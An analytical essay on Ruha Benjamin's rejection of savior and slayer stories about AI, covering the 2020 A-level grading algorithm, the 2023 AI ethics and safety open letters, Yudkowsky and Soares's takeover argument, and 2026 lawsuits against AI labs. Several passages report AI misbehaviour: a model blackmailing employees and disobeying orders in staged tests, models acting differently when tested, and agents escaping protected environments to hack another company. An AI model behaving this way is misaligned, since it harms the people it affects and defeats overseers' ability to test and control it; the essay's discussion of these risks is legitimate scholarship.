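# Ruha Benjamin's rejection of both utopian and doom framings of AI

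## Benjamin's work and the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

Ruha Benjamin is an American sociologist at Princeton University, where she teaches African American studies. She studies how science and technology perpetuate social inequality. In talks, interviews and an essay, most of them from 2023 and 2024, she has argued that the popular stories in which artificial intelligence saves humanity or destroys it rest on the same mistake and serve the same people. Her argument grew out of her earlier work on race, medicine and software. It also entered a dispute between people who worry about what AI does now and people who worry about what it may do later.

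Benjamin's first book, *People's Science* (2013), was about California's public stem cell programme. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Ruha Benjamin* (2024), it dealt with a recurring problem in medical research, in which scientists enrol people from marginalised groups as subjects without any guarantee that they will receive the resulting treatments. In *Race After Technology* (2019), she examined algorithms and automated systems with the same suspicion. In 2020 she founded the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab at Princeton, where students, organisers and artists work on harms that technology causes or passes on. *Viral Justice* (2022) mixes memoir with accounts of small local efforts, such as doulas' work on birth equity and tenants' organising against the legacy of redlining. She published *Imagination: A Manifesto* in 2024, and the MacArthur Foundation awarded her a fellowship that October.

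### The New Jim Code

The most widely adopted idea from *Race After Technology* is the "New Jim Code". Jim Crow was the system of laws that segregated Black Americans in the South until the 1960s. The legal scholar Michelle Alexander called mass imprisonment "the New Jim Crow" because, she argues, it does under race-neutral law much of what segregation did openly. Benjamin adapts Alexander's phrase to describe new technologies that reproduce existing inequalities while their makers and users consider them more objective than the discriminatory systems of the past.

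Some of her cases are small. *The Ghost in the Machine*, The Nation's review of the book, recounts her example of automatic soap dispensers that don't detect dark-skinned hands. The sensor relies on reflected infrared light, and darker skin absorbs more of it. Benjamin accepts this explanation but asks why the manufacturer chose that sensor and how nobody noticed the problem in testing. Other cases have more at stake, such as software that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending using records from police forces that stopped and searched people in some neighbourhoods far more than in others.

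The linguist John McWhorter has objected that no one at Google set out to mislabel Black people, but Benjamin's account doesn't require intent. She expects that a Black programmer under the same workplace pressures could well write the same code. This makes the New Jim Code a claim about results, which can be checked.

### The A-level grades of 2020

Benjamin still uses the example of Britain's A-level grading during the pandemic. In a lecture in Singapore on 22 November 2026, reported in *American scholar Ruha Benjamin on seeding a new reality with AI* (Ong, 2026), she described how the authorities used a predictive algorithm to grade pupils who could not sit the exams, which decide university places. She said that pupils at working-class and more diverse schools got lower grades than wealthier, whiter pupils, and that the system was "reflecting and reproducing existing forms of inequity".

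All four nations of the United Kingdom used some such model. England's is the best documented. Ofqual, the exam regulator there, asked teachers for two things in each subject: the grade each pupil would most likely have got, and a ranking of the pupils from best to worst. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out what the exam boards then did. For each grade, they worked out the share of a school's pupils who should reach it or better:

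P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of pupils who reached that grade at the same school, in the same subject, in recent years. The rest of the formula corrects for how able this year's group was. The boards used GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, to predict results for the 2020 pupils (q) and the earlier pupils (p), and took the difference. They scaled down this correction by r, which reflects how many pupils had GCSE records on file.

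Ofqual's worked example is a school that had entered 89 pupils over three years, of whom 6.7% got an A*, the top grade. The 2020 group had slightly better GCSEs, which gave a prediction of 6.5% against 5.2% for their predecessors, and r was 0.89. So P = 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or about 7.9%. In a group of 35 that meant three A*s, and they went to the first three names in the teachers' ranking. The same sum at the other end of the scale left the 35th pupil with a U, a fail, because four of the earlier 89 had failed. (These grades were provisional: the boards afterwards moved the boundaries a little, nationally, to hit the expected totals.)

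The calculation did not use the teacher's grade, and it counted a pupil's own GCSE results only as part of the group's. A brilliant pupil at a school with few past A*s was competing for very few top grades.

Small groups were an exception. *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, by Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, explains that Ofqual thought the statistics too weak for groups of fewer than five, so those pupils kept their teachers' grades. Groups of five to 15 got a blend of teachers' grades and statistical results.

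On results day, 13 August, 39.1% of 718,276 A-level grades were lower than the teachers had submitted, nearly all of them by one grade. Only 2.2% were higher. Ofqual cut grades because the teachers' grades would have raised the share of entries at A or above from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%, far beyond any normal change. But the cuts were uneven. The table draws on Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Independent schools charge fees, and further education colleges are public colleges that also teach vocational courses.

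| Type of school | A or above, 2019 | A or above, 2020 model | A or above, 2020 after the reversal | Teachers' grades the model lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% | 33.8% |
| Academy | 23.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% | 39.7% |
| Comprehensive | 19.5% | 22.1% | 32.7% | 41.2% |
| Sixth form college | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% | 39.8% |
| Further education college | 12.3% | 13.7% | 23.9% | 45.6% |
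| Secondary modern | 16.4% | 19.5% | 27.9% | 34.5% |

The share of grades at A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points at independent schools, 2.7 at comprehensives and almost nothing at sixth form colleges. Ofqual attributes the differences mainly to an exception for small groups, whose grades were not set by the model. By its counts, about 8% of entries from independent schools were in such groups, compared with 5% at comprehensives and 0.6% at sixth form colleges.

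Results by family background are more mixed than results by school type. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) sorts pupils into thirds by how deprived their home area was. At grade C and above, the model lowered the teachers' figures by 10.4 points for the poorest third and 8.3 for the best-off third. At A and above, the reduction was larger for the best-off third, at 11.4 points compared with 10.4 for the poorest. The gap between the two groups at A and above shrank slightly, from 7.6 points in 2019 to 7.3, whereas the teachers' grades would have widened it to 8.4.

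Noden and colleagues looked at the 10.3% of candidates whose grades fell by three or more in total across their subjects. They found no link with socio-economic background once they allowed for school and subject. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the model carried past patterns forward through each school's previous results, and allowing for school hides much of that effect. They also lacked background data for over 40% of candidates at independent schools.

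Benjamin's statement that pupils at poorer schools got lower grades is true, but it would be true of any ordinary exam year. Her stronger claim, that the system reproduced existing inequality, is well supported, because the model started from each school's past results. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* notes that the regulators tested for fairness on the premise that gaps between groups should not widen, and found that they did not. A model that copies the previous year's gaps would pass that test. The figures don't support the idea that the algorithm made things worse for poor pupils in general.

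The second half of her definition, the appearance of neutrality, fits for only a few days, because pupils and parents did not accept the grades as objective. On 17 August Ofqual let every pupil have the higher of the two grades. Independent schools' lead over comprehensives at A or above then grew to 27.7 points, up from 23.8 in 2019 and 26.6 under the model. Returning to human judgement did not remove the inequality either. This would hardly surprise Benjamin, who holds that prejudice enters a system through the people and records behind it.

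### Imagination as something people fight over

Ministers had told Ofqual to keep national results close to those of earlier years. So before anyone wrote a formula, someone had already imagined what fair results would look like. Benjamin's later work is about this act of imagining. In an interview on Barnes & Noble's podcast *Poured Over*, she recalls working out the idea of imagination as a battleground while touring with *Race After Technology*, as a lesson she drew from the book but had not written in it.

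Benjamin told Hendrix (2024), in *Imagining 2025 and Beyond with Dr. Ruha Benjamin*, that imagination, though usually associated with play and creativity, is "not a straightforward good". Some shared visions do harm, such as the belief that one group can do well only if another loses, or what she calls the eugenic imagination, which ranks people and treats some as disposable. Such visions matter because people with power write them into laws, policies and infrastructure that everyone else has to live with. This is why Benjamin writes, in a line from her book quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Imagination* (2023), that "it matters whose imaginations get to materialize as our shared future."

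Her example for Hendrix was Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google that planned a high-tech district on the Toronto waterfront. The company invited Indigenous residents to a consultation and then, she says, issued a report that ignored all their recommendations. The example illustrates who gets to do the imagining, but it does not prove that powerful visions win, since Sidewalk Labs gave up the project in 2020. Her remark that a force becomes less visible as it grows more powerful is also a problem. Taken strictly, it would make a lack of evidence for a dominant vision count as evidence for it. The idea is better supported when someone can point to the document or design choice that the vision shaped, as with the exam grades.

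She doesn't think the choice always goes badly. She also described researchers who were building a tool to predict patients' pain. Doctors are known to underrate the pain of Black patients, so a system trained on doctors' reports would have learned to do the same. The team trained it on patients' own reports instead, and by her account the predictions became more accurate and less biased.

### Two camps and three texts

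The grading model was a set of prediction tables, far cruder than a chatbot, but the concerns about it are typical of **AI ethics**. This field is research and advocacy on the harms AI systems do now, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour, and on who holds power over the systems. **AI safety** is research and advocacy on preventing AI systems, especially very capable future ones, from causing catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. Many people in AI safety are thinking of **artificial general intelligence (AGI)**, an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. They most fear **existential risk**, a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

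These definitions are compatible, since a person can want both fair exam grades and human survival. But the two groups compete for attention from the same journalists and lawmakers, and in the spring of 2023, months after the release of ChatGPT, their competition became a public fight.

The dispute began with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published in March 2023, the week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. During the pause, the labs were to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, watermarks on AI-generated material and legal liability for harm. It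 warned of propaganda, lost jobs and nonhuman minds that might one day replace humans. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The list eventually passed 30,000 names, but no leading lab paused.

The letter's first footnote cited a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, as evidence that AI poses serious risks. The paper described language models as systems that string words together from patterns in their training data without any grasp of meaning, and warned about bias, environmental harm and people's readiness to see a mind where there is none. Its four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply to the letter on 31 March. They agreed with some of its proposals, including watermarking, but said that fearmongering and hype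 about imaginary "powerful digital minds" drowned those out. They were concerned with harms that they said companies were already causing: exploited workers, data taken without consent, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called for regulation rather than a pause, and wanted companies to be forced to disclose their training data and the design of their models, label synthetic media, and answer for what their products put out.

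The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published the third text on 30 May. Its single sentence said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center kept it short so that people who disagreed about remedies could still sign. Bengio and Russell signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and the heads of three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The May statement asked for no particular measure, whereas the March letter, which none of those three had signed, had asked their companies to stop some of their work.

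## The two stories and the assumption they share

In October 2023, a little over four months after the extinction statement, Benjamin discussed these visions of the future in a twelve-minute TED talk. She gave it at TEDWomen, a conference held in Atlanta from 11 to 13 October, according to Georgia's public broadcaster, GPB (2023). TED published the recording in November.

Benjamin opened *Is Technology Our Savior — or Our Slayer?* by criticizing a "small sliver of humanity" that invests in space travel, AI superintelligence and underground bunkers but dismisses health care and housing for all as unimaginable. She had seen the same priorities as a graduate student at Berkeley in the early 2000s. Scientists there were growing heart cells that beat in a petri dish, and billions of dollars were going into the future of medicine, but health care for everyone counted as far-fetched. She calls this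 a "lopsided imagination".

In Benjamin's account, the same few people sell everyone else two stories about the future. In the **utopian framing**, Silicon Valley's story, technology is our savior, and AI will solve humanity's main problems if left to advance. Chatbots, virtual assistants and driverless cars meet every want instantly, and people eventually merge with their machines and become superhuman. In the **doom framing**, the story Hollywood prefers, technology is our slayer, and AI will dominate or destroy us. Benjamin described this story as *The Hunger Games* meets *Blade Runner* meets *The Matrix*, with ruthless people, permanent inequality, and technology that displaces and dominates humanity.

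The utopian and doom stories end differently, but Benjamin said that in both, technology is "in the driver's seat, propelled by a will of its own". She repeated the point in a lecture at the University of Rhode Island in February 2024, this time using *The Terminator* as her film example. She added that the "humans behind the screen" are missing from both scripts (University of Rhode Island, 2024).

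Her example there was a 2021 advertisement in which a Black woman imagines Amazon's assistant Alexa in the body of the actor Michael B. Jordan. Benjamin set the ad, which viewers might see as a step towards inclusive design, beside a news photo of a Black woman at an Amazon workers' protest. She asked whether that woman would want inclusive technology to give her a "sexy Black Alexa" or to change the algorithms that speed up her packing. Both the savior story and the slayer story leave out the people at Amazon who decide what those algorithms reward.

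### The argument step by step

Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. People who tell the savior story treat technology as something that moves by itself, and ask only what it will do for us.
2. People who tell the slayer story treat it the same way, and ask only what it will do to us.
3. In fact people make technology, and their values, assumptions and interests shape what they make.
4. So both stories leave out the part of the process that people can change.
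5. Anyone who believes either story gives up power that they actually have.

The mistake is called **technological determinism**, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society, while human choices count for little. Benjamin mostly avoids the term. Ong reports that when she used it in her Singapore lecture in November 2026, she called it "just a fancy way of saying" that we assume technology is in the driver's seat.

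Determinists claim that nothing people decide will change what gets invented, and that an invention pushes society one way whatever people do with it. Benjamin rejects both claims. On the first, she told an audience in Maine in November 2023 that looking at technology's impact is "only half the story" (Bowdoin College, *Ruha Benjamin Reimagines Technology, Shares Ideas for Dismantling Discriminatory Design*, 2023). The other half is what goes into it, including the history behind the data. On the second, she told Hesselbein (2025) in an interview in Milan that social media platforms censor people, and people respond by changing their spelling and inventing memes to trip up the algorithms. She called it a constant tug of war. So she allows that technology has effects of its own but denies that they are fixed in advance.

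Step 3 is hard to dispute, as the A-level grades showed. The weaker steps are the ones about what the storytellers believe.

### Films and forecasts

Benjamin's evidence for the slayer story is a list of films, and even her reading of the films is rather loose. In *The Hunger Games*, a human government uses technology to terrorise its subjects, and no machines rebel. The plot of *Terminator 2* (1991) depends on people being able to change what gets built. The heroes track down the engineer whose research will lead to the killer machines, and he helps them destroy it.

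The bigger problem is that Benjamin compares forecasts with fiction. Executives and investors tell the savior story and mean it as a forecast. Salon quotes the investor Marc Andreessen promising that AI will help with everything from curing all diseases to interstellar travel, and Sam Altman of OpenAI saying much the same. She sets them against screenwriters, who were not forecasting anything. AI safety researchers do forecast disaster, but showing that *The Matrix* leaves out human choice doesn't show that their forecasts leave it out too.

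Whether the argument applies to them depends on what "a will of its own" means. It could mean that nobody can steer AI's development, or that a finished system may act against its makers' intentions. The second claim can be true even if the first is false, because people could freely choose how to develop AI and still build a system that acts in ways they didn't intend.

Benjamin denies that AI development is beyond anyone's control. Arguments for existential risk from a rogue AI depend on a different claim, that a finished system could escape human control.

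Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are a good test because few people are more pessimistic about AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that the first superintelligence, an AI smarter than humans, will kill everyone, whoever builds it. In *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, a critical review of the book, Konstantinou gives Yudkowsky's probability of doom as 99.5% and Soares's as above 95%.

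They argue that a company can train an AI to be helpful, and the AI may mostly act helpfully in training, but it can end up wanting something else. They compare this to evolution, which produced humans by selecting for reproduction, yet humans invented birth control. Whatever a system wants, it will find that more power and less human interference help it get there, so systems with very different goals will behave the same way. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. They conclude that a superintelligence that behaved this way would win a conflict with humans.

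This argument doesn't require the technology to build itself. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide, indefinite ban on frontier AI research, which would be pointless if they thought nobody could steer. Soares uses Benjamin's metaphor when he says that if your car is heading for a cliff, you don't discuss "gravity risk", you stop the car. His advice assumes that someone is driving. The book's prediction also holds only if somebody starts building. Konstantinou draws from this a lesson that Benjamin shares and that students of technology and society learn in their first course: politics shapes technology, so people should decide together what to build.

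Yudkowsky and Soares do sound like determinists about what happens once the AI is built. They admit they can't calculate the path to extinction, but they say they know where almost all paths lead. Konstantinou gives good reasons to doubt that. He objects that they slide from an AI that seeks some power to one that seeks as much as possible, when wanting to cross the street doesn't compel anyone to conquer the city. He also suspects that they modelled their AI on a rapacious Silicon Valley billionaire, and Benjamin might have said the same. These objections concern how a finished system would behave. The fact that people build technology doesn't settle that question, so the objections have to be argued separately.

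Benjamin's work should make her receptive to the idea that systems do things their makers never intended, as the soap dispensers did. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that builders put things into their systems without seeing them. But unlike a soap dispenser, an AI agent that carries out long tasks without supervision may be pursuing something.

### Who can steer

Benjamin's argument tends to skip a position in between, that humanity could stop or redirect AI but no single company or country can, because its rivals would carry on. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a worldwide ban for this reason. Konstantinou notes that the heads of the three labs who signed the extinction statement are racing to build the technology it warns about. A lab head who says "if we stop, the others won't" isn't necessarily a determinist. The claim may be an excuse or an accurate description of a race, and we can find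 out by looking at what the rivals would do.

A student put a version of this to Benjamin at Harvey Mudd College, where she gave a lecture with the same savior and slayer lines. According to The Student Life's *From artificial intelligence to collective wisdom*, the student asked whether the contest is between technology and people or between rich people and the rest of us. Benjamin answered that the elite know the harm they have created, and pointed to cooperatives as a different way to make digital tools. That amounts to choosing the student's second option. But then most people do lack control over technology, and telling them that technology itself isn't in control won't change that.

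Steering AI could also get harder over time. Today's frontier models need huge data centres, which inspectors can find. Konstantinou points out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so AI must be able to run on far less power, and a dangerous system might one day run somewhere small and hard to monitor. A ban that works now might then stop working. This isn't determinism either, but the claim that people can steer AI needs to specify the period it covers.

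Konstantinou also cites a different version of the charge that both sides share a mistake. The science writer Adam Becker, reviewing the same book in *The Atlantic*, argued that doomers and utopians have the same faith in AI's godlike power and differ only on whether the result will be good or bad. This fits the real forecasters much better than the driver's seat claim does. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about whether to stop developing AI, but both expect it to become enormously powerful. We can't tell whether they're wrong about that by analyzing storytelling, because it depends on what AI can do.

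### When a model fails its tests

Anthropic has staged simulations to find out how dangerous its systems are, and Konstantinou notes that in some of them its Claude model disobeyed orders or tried to blackmail employees. This supports the claim that finished systems may act against their makers' intentions, at least in a mild form, though misbehaviour in a staged test is very far from extinction.

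Suppose a company found that a new model often deceived its testers, and cancelled the release. The company would have got a model it didn't want, but people would still have decided whether to release it. This case would fit both Benjamin's view of development and the safety researchers' view of systems.

Benjamin's central argument in her Parker Lecture, given in Washington on 10 September 2026, was that the people and companies behind AI, not the technology itself, are responsible for its harms. The organisers' account, UCC Media Justice Ministry's *Unlearn, imagine, build anew*, lists the myth that technology has a will of its own among the things she wants the public to unlearn. As evidence that people can push back, she cited research on community fights against data centres, which found that two out of three targeted projects had been blocked or delayed. That figure doesn't separate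 blocked projects from delayed ones, and it covers only projects that people chose to fight.

Benjamin is right about responsibility. If a farmer's bull gores a walker, the farmer has to pay and can't blame the bull. A company that released a model after seeing it deceive testers would be in an even worse position. But knowing who will be to blame doesn't tell anyone how likely the harm is or how to prevent it. Benjamin's remark in Singapore that belief in a self-willed AI serves its makers conflates blame with risk. A company could use talk of a wayward machine to dodge blame, and the machine could still be wayward.

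The two meanings of "a will of its own" connect at one point. A company can hold back a deceptive model only if its tests expose the problem, and Konstantinou mentions that existing systems seem to behave differently when conditions resemble a test. If a future model behaved well until its release, its makers could still choose whether to release it, but they would be relying on bad information. In the scenario Yudkowsky and Soares fear most, the misbehaving system then takes control permanently. So whether people can steer AI depends partly on how well they can understand and control what they have already built.

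### Ustopia

Benjamin's alternative to both stories is **ustopia**. The novelist Margaret Atwood coined the word by combining "utopia" and "dystopia" because she thinks each contains a hidden version of the other, as she explains in *In Other Worlds* (2011). A perfect society has prisoners somewhere, and a nightmare society usually began as someone's plan for a perfect one. Benjamin emphasizes the "us" in the word, using it in the TED talk for "the fact that the future is us".

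That change gives the word two meanings that don't fit together very well. Sometimes it describes whatever future people make. Benjamin says our future will be as loathsome or loving as we are, and on that reading a brutal police state would also be a ustopia, since people would have made it. At other times the word names an ideal, a society that puts collective well-being above concentrated wealth and where everyone has what they need to thrive, although tensions remain. The description is close to a truism, and it takes further argument to get from there to the ideal, which is a political programme that plenty of people would dispute.

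The nearest rival to Benjamin's term "ustopia" is "protopia". The technology writer Kevin Kelly coined it to mean a world that gets slightly better each year. The futures consultant Monika Bielskyte later reworked it into something much closer to Benjamin's idea. She told Salon that utopias have no place for disabled, queer and other marginalised people, and that designers should work with a community and never just for it. Benjamin likewise says that utopias require exclusion. The terms differ mostly in emphasis. Kelly's protopia is about the pace and direction of change, Bielskyte's is about what a good future would contain, and ustopia is about who makes that future.

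Benjamin has kept developing the idea. Her second Tanner Lecture at Harvard, in April 2025, was titled "Dystopia, Utopia, or UStopia?" (Mahindra Humanities Center, *The Tanner Lectures with Ruha Benjamin*, 2025). In December 2024 she told Hendrix that she was writing a book, tentatively titled *Ustopia: A Bullshit Detective's Guide to the Future*, which would not come out in 2025. It doesn't seem to have appeared yet, since speaker biographies from the American Library Association (2026) in February and the conference site Sched (2026) in June still describe *Imagination* as her recent book.

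### Barcelona's experiment

Her main example of a ustopia under construction is Decidim (Catalan for "we decide"), a digital platform in Barcelona. Residents use it to propose policies, comment on each other's proposals and follow what the city does with them. They also meet in person in their neighbourhoods. The software is open source, so anyone can inspect and reuse it, and Benjamin says over 80 other cities have reused it. By her figures, more than 40,000 residents have submitted proposals, and about 70% of the government's action plan came directly from them.

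She named no source for these numbers in the talk, and they are weaker evidence than they seem. Barcelona has about 1.6 million people, so 40,000 is roughly one in forty, and people who file policy proposals are unlikely to be typical of the rest. The 70% is a share of the plan, so it doesn't show how many proposals the council turned down, or how many of the adopted ones it had wanted anyway. If a city government already favours bike lanes and residents propose them, the plan will match the proposals even though residents changed nobody's mind. A fair test would count the measures that entered or left the plan because of what residents said.

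Some of Benjamin's details are also inaccurate. She said the experiment had been running for almost ten years, but the Decidim platform opened in 2016, seven years before her talk. She described Superblocks, the scheme that keeps through traffic out of groups of city blocks, as covering 12 city districts, but Barcelona has only ten districts, and a superblock is far smaller than any of them. City planners were trying the idea in the Gràcia neighbourhood in the 2000s, well before residents could make proposals on Decidim.

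Still, Decidim is a counterexample to determinism. People wanted software for public decisions, so they wrote it and made it open, where a commercial platform would have been closed. It's weaker as a model for AI, because residents who help steer a city's housing policy have no comparable say over what a lab in San Francisco trains next.

Benjamin's advice is less helpful when a decision depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose an official must decide whether a company may train a model that some experts think has a small chance of causing a catastrophe and others think has none. Benjamin would tell the official that training the model is a choice, not an inevitability, that the company's interests have shaped what it says about the model, and that the people who would bear the risk should have a say. This is sound advice that officials often forget. But two officials could both follow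 it and still disagree, with one refusing because they put the risk at 50% and the other agreeing because they put it at one in a million.

Decidim works on questions where residents know things that planners don't, such as which street is dangerous, and where the city can undo a mistake. If a Superblock fails, the council can let the cars back in. Residents have no such local knowledge about whether a new AI model will deceive its operators, and some mistakes would be permanent. Public deliberation could still help decide how much risk people should accept, and in exchange for what, because that isn't a technical question. The size of the risk is a technical question, and Konstantinou, who shares much of Benjamin's politics, thinks any coalition against the dangers of AI will eventually have to take a position on it. Members who believed Yudkowsky's odds might support bombing a rogue data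 centre, which would appal those who didn't.

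## The claim that hype and doom serve the same elite

In her TED talk, Benjamin said that a few people sell the public both the utopian and the doom stories about AI, but she didn't explain what they gain by frightening their own customers. She gave a motive a year later in her *Los Angeles Review of Books* essay *The New Artificial Intelligentsia* (2024).

The essay opens with a 2016 talk at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, in which Benjamin described biased algorithms. A mathematician in the audience politely agreed that the problem mattered, then assured her that AI would eventually show people how to solve it. Benjamin took this as earnest faith. She is much less charitable to the "artificial intelligentsia", her name for the technology leaders who present themselves as guides to humanity's future.

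Benjamin repeated the essay's central passage nearly word for word in April 2025, in the first of her two Tanner Lectures on Human Values at Harvard. If "AI evangelists" can convince people that AGI is possible, imminent and dangerous, she said, "we might be compelled to entrust our fate to them". The Nerd Reich's *‘We can call bullshit on their eugenic futures’* quotes her description of hype and doom as "two sides of the same Bitcoin".

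Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

- Technology leaders persuade the public that AGI is possible, imminent and dangerous.
- People who believe this entrust their fate to whoever claims to manage the danger.
- The people who claim to manage it are the people building it.
- They use the public's trust to keep their power and carry on as before.

According to the lecture's abstract, published by the Mahindra Humanities Center, these leaders also pose as guardians while they "help engineer the crises against which we must guard".

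Benjamin extends the charge to AI safety. She writes in the essay that safety principles, teams and initiatives are multiplying "in part to hoard power and resources", and that the aim is to lull the public into acquiescence. The words "in part" allow for sincere safety researchers, though her claim about the aim weakens that concession.

### Who gives the warnings

The builders and the self-declared managers overlap, since the heads of three leading labs signed the 2023 extinction statement. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes such warnings from the companies' leaders at length. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would most likely end the world, and that there would be great companies in the meantime.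 Dario Amodei puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon.

Musk made his remark in 2014 and Altman made his in 2015, before they and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. Neither had an AI lab to protect at the time, which complicates the claim about their motive. But they then used the danger as a reason to start one, which fits the pattern Benjamin describes.

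Some of the most powerful people in the industry also refuse to warn of extinction. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Lovely writes that Google's co-founder Larry Page, worth about $120 billion, has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". Benjamin could rightly answer that an elite can sell AI with both hype and doom, but her argument about fear would then apply only to the heads of a few labs and wouldn't explain Page's position.

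Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are harder to fit into Benjamin's argument. Hinton no longer works for Google. Bengio is a university professor, but he also founded a safety nonprofit, LawZero, which gives him an interest in donors taking the danger seriously. Industry can also influence researchers without paying them a salary. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science papers.

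But this kind of influence doesn't explain why the two men backed a California bill in 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. The governor vetoed the bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety plans and let the state sue them.

Adam Becker makes a version of the charge that doesn't depend on motives. In a passage quoted by Religion News Service, he writes that people who predict that superintelligence will destroy humanity "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve everything, and he thinks this is true even of the sincere ones. Hinton's good character therefore doesn't answer Becker's argument. But Becker has to show that the warnings help the companies, and the companies clearly didn't think so in the fight over SB 1047.

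### Self-serving and true

A roofer who says your roof leaks probably wants the job, so it makes sense to have someone else check it.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for hacking. The company defines a model at that level as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The warning was also an advertisement, because it implied to customers and investors that the product was extremely powerful. Readers of Benjamin's essay would have had good reason to be suspicious of it.

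Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, builds "cyber ranges" to test AI models. These are simulated company networks that a model must break into. The first, The Last Ones, was a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

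The AI Security Institute's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

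The test showed that OpenAI's warning about hacking was more than marketing. But the test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. So the result doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company, and it has no direct bearing on extinction.

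The test also shows how much outside inspectors rely on the companies. The institute needed models without their safeguards, and presumably OpenAI had to provide them. If the labs stopped cooperating, the public would again have to rely on the labs' own claims.

Benjamin's line about Bitcoin suggests that hype and doom are equally fake, but her argument about power doesn't need either to be fake. People who offer protection from a danger have the most leverage when the danger is real. If AGI is dangerous, it's even more worrying that a few executives have appointed themselves to manage it, so Benjamin could accept the warnings and still object to the people giving them.

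### Fear and trust

Altman's behaviour in 2023 largely fits Benjamin's argument, since he seemed to support regulation in general more than any specific law. On 16 May he told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Eight days later he said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, which the EU was then drafting, though he took this back within days.

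The companies have kept a great deal of control since then. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that President Trump has so far encouraged them to police themselves. But the administration's stated reason is competition with China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The fear of losing that race is different from the fear in Benjamin's argument.

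The November lawsuit is a counterexample to the idea that frightened people hand over their fate. The plaintiffs believe the executives. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," they write, and then, "Defendants must be stopped." They argue that the companies are breaking California's law against unfair business practices by creating a public nuisance, a harm to the community's health and safety. They want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying new models.

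Their complaint relies on more than executives' statements. It begins in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments inside OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI took days to notice.

The plaintiffs also object that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable". Benjamin has made this complaint for years, but unlike her, the plaintiffs accept the doom framing.

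State governments have also gone to court. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October, seeking an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values. Florida's request was still pending when Claims Journal reported on these cases in mid-November.

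A few lawsuits show that fear can turn people against the companies, but not how most people react to it. Benjamin's wording, "might be compelled", allows for that reaction. Much probably depends on who else people can turn to. They may well turn to the labs if they think only the labs understand AI, but they could turn instead to a court or a government institute that looks capable of acting.

Benjamin has noticed the resistance herself. In *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI*, a conversation with Hendrix (2026), she said that Microsoft had listed community opposition to data centres as a liability in an earnings report. She also said that technology companies are laying off engineers while paying communications staff six-figure salaries. If she's right, the companies are trying hard to shape how people see AI, and a good part of the public isn't convinced.

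### Whether the companies carry on as before

Benjamin's suspicion of safety teams has some support. Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed in *AI safety on whose terms?* that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems.

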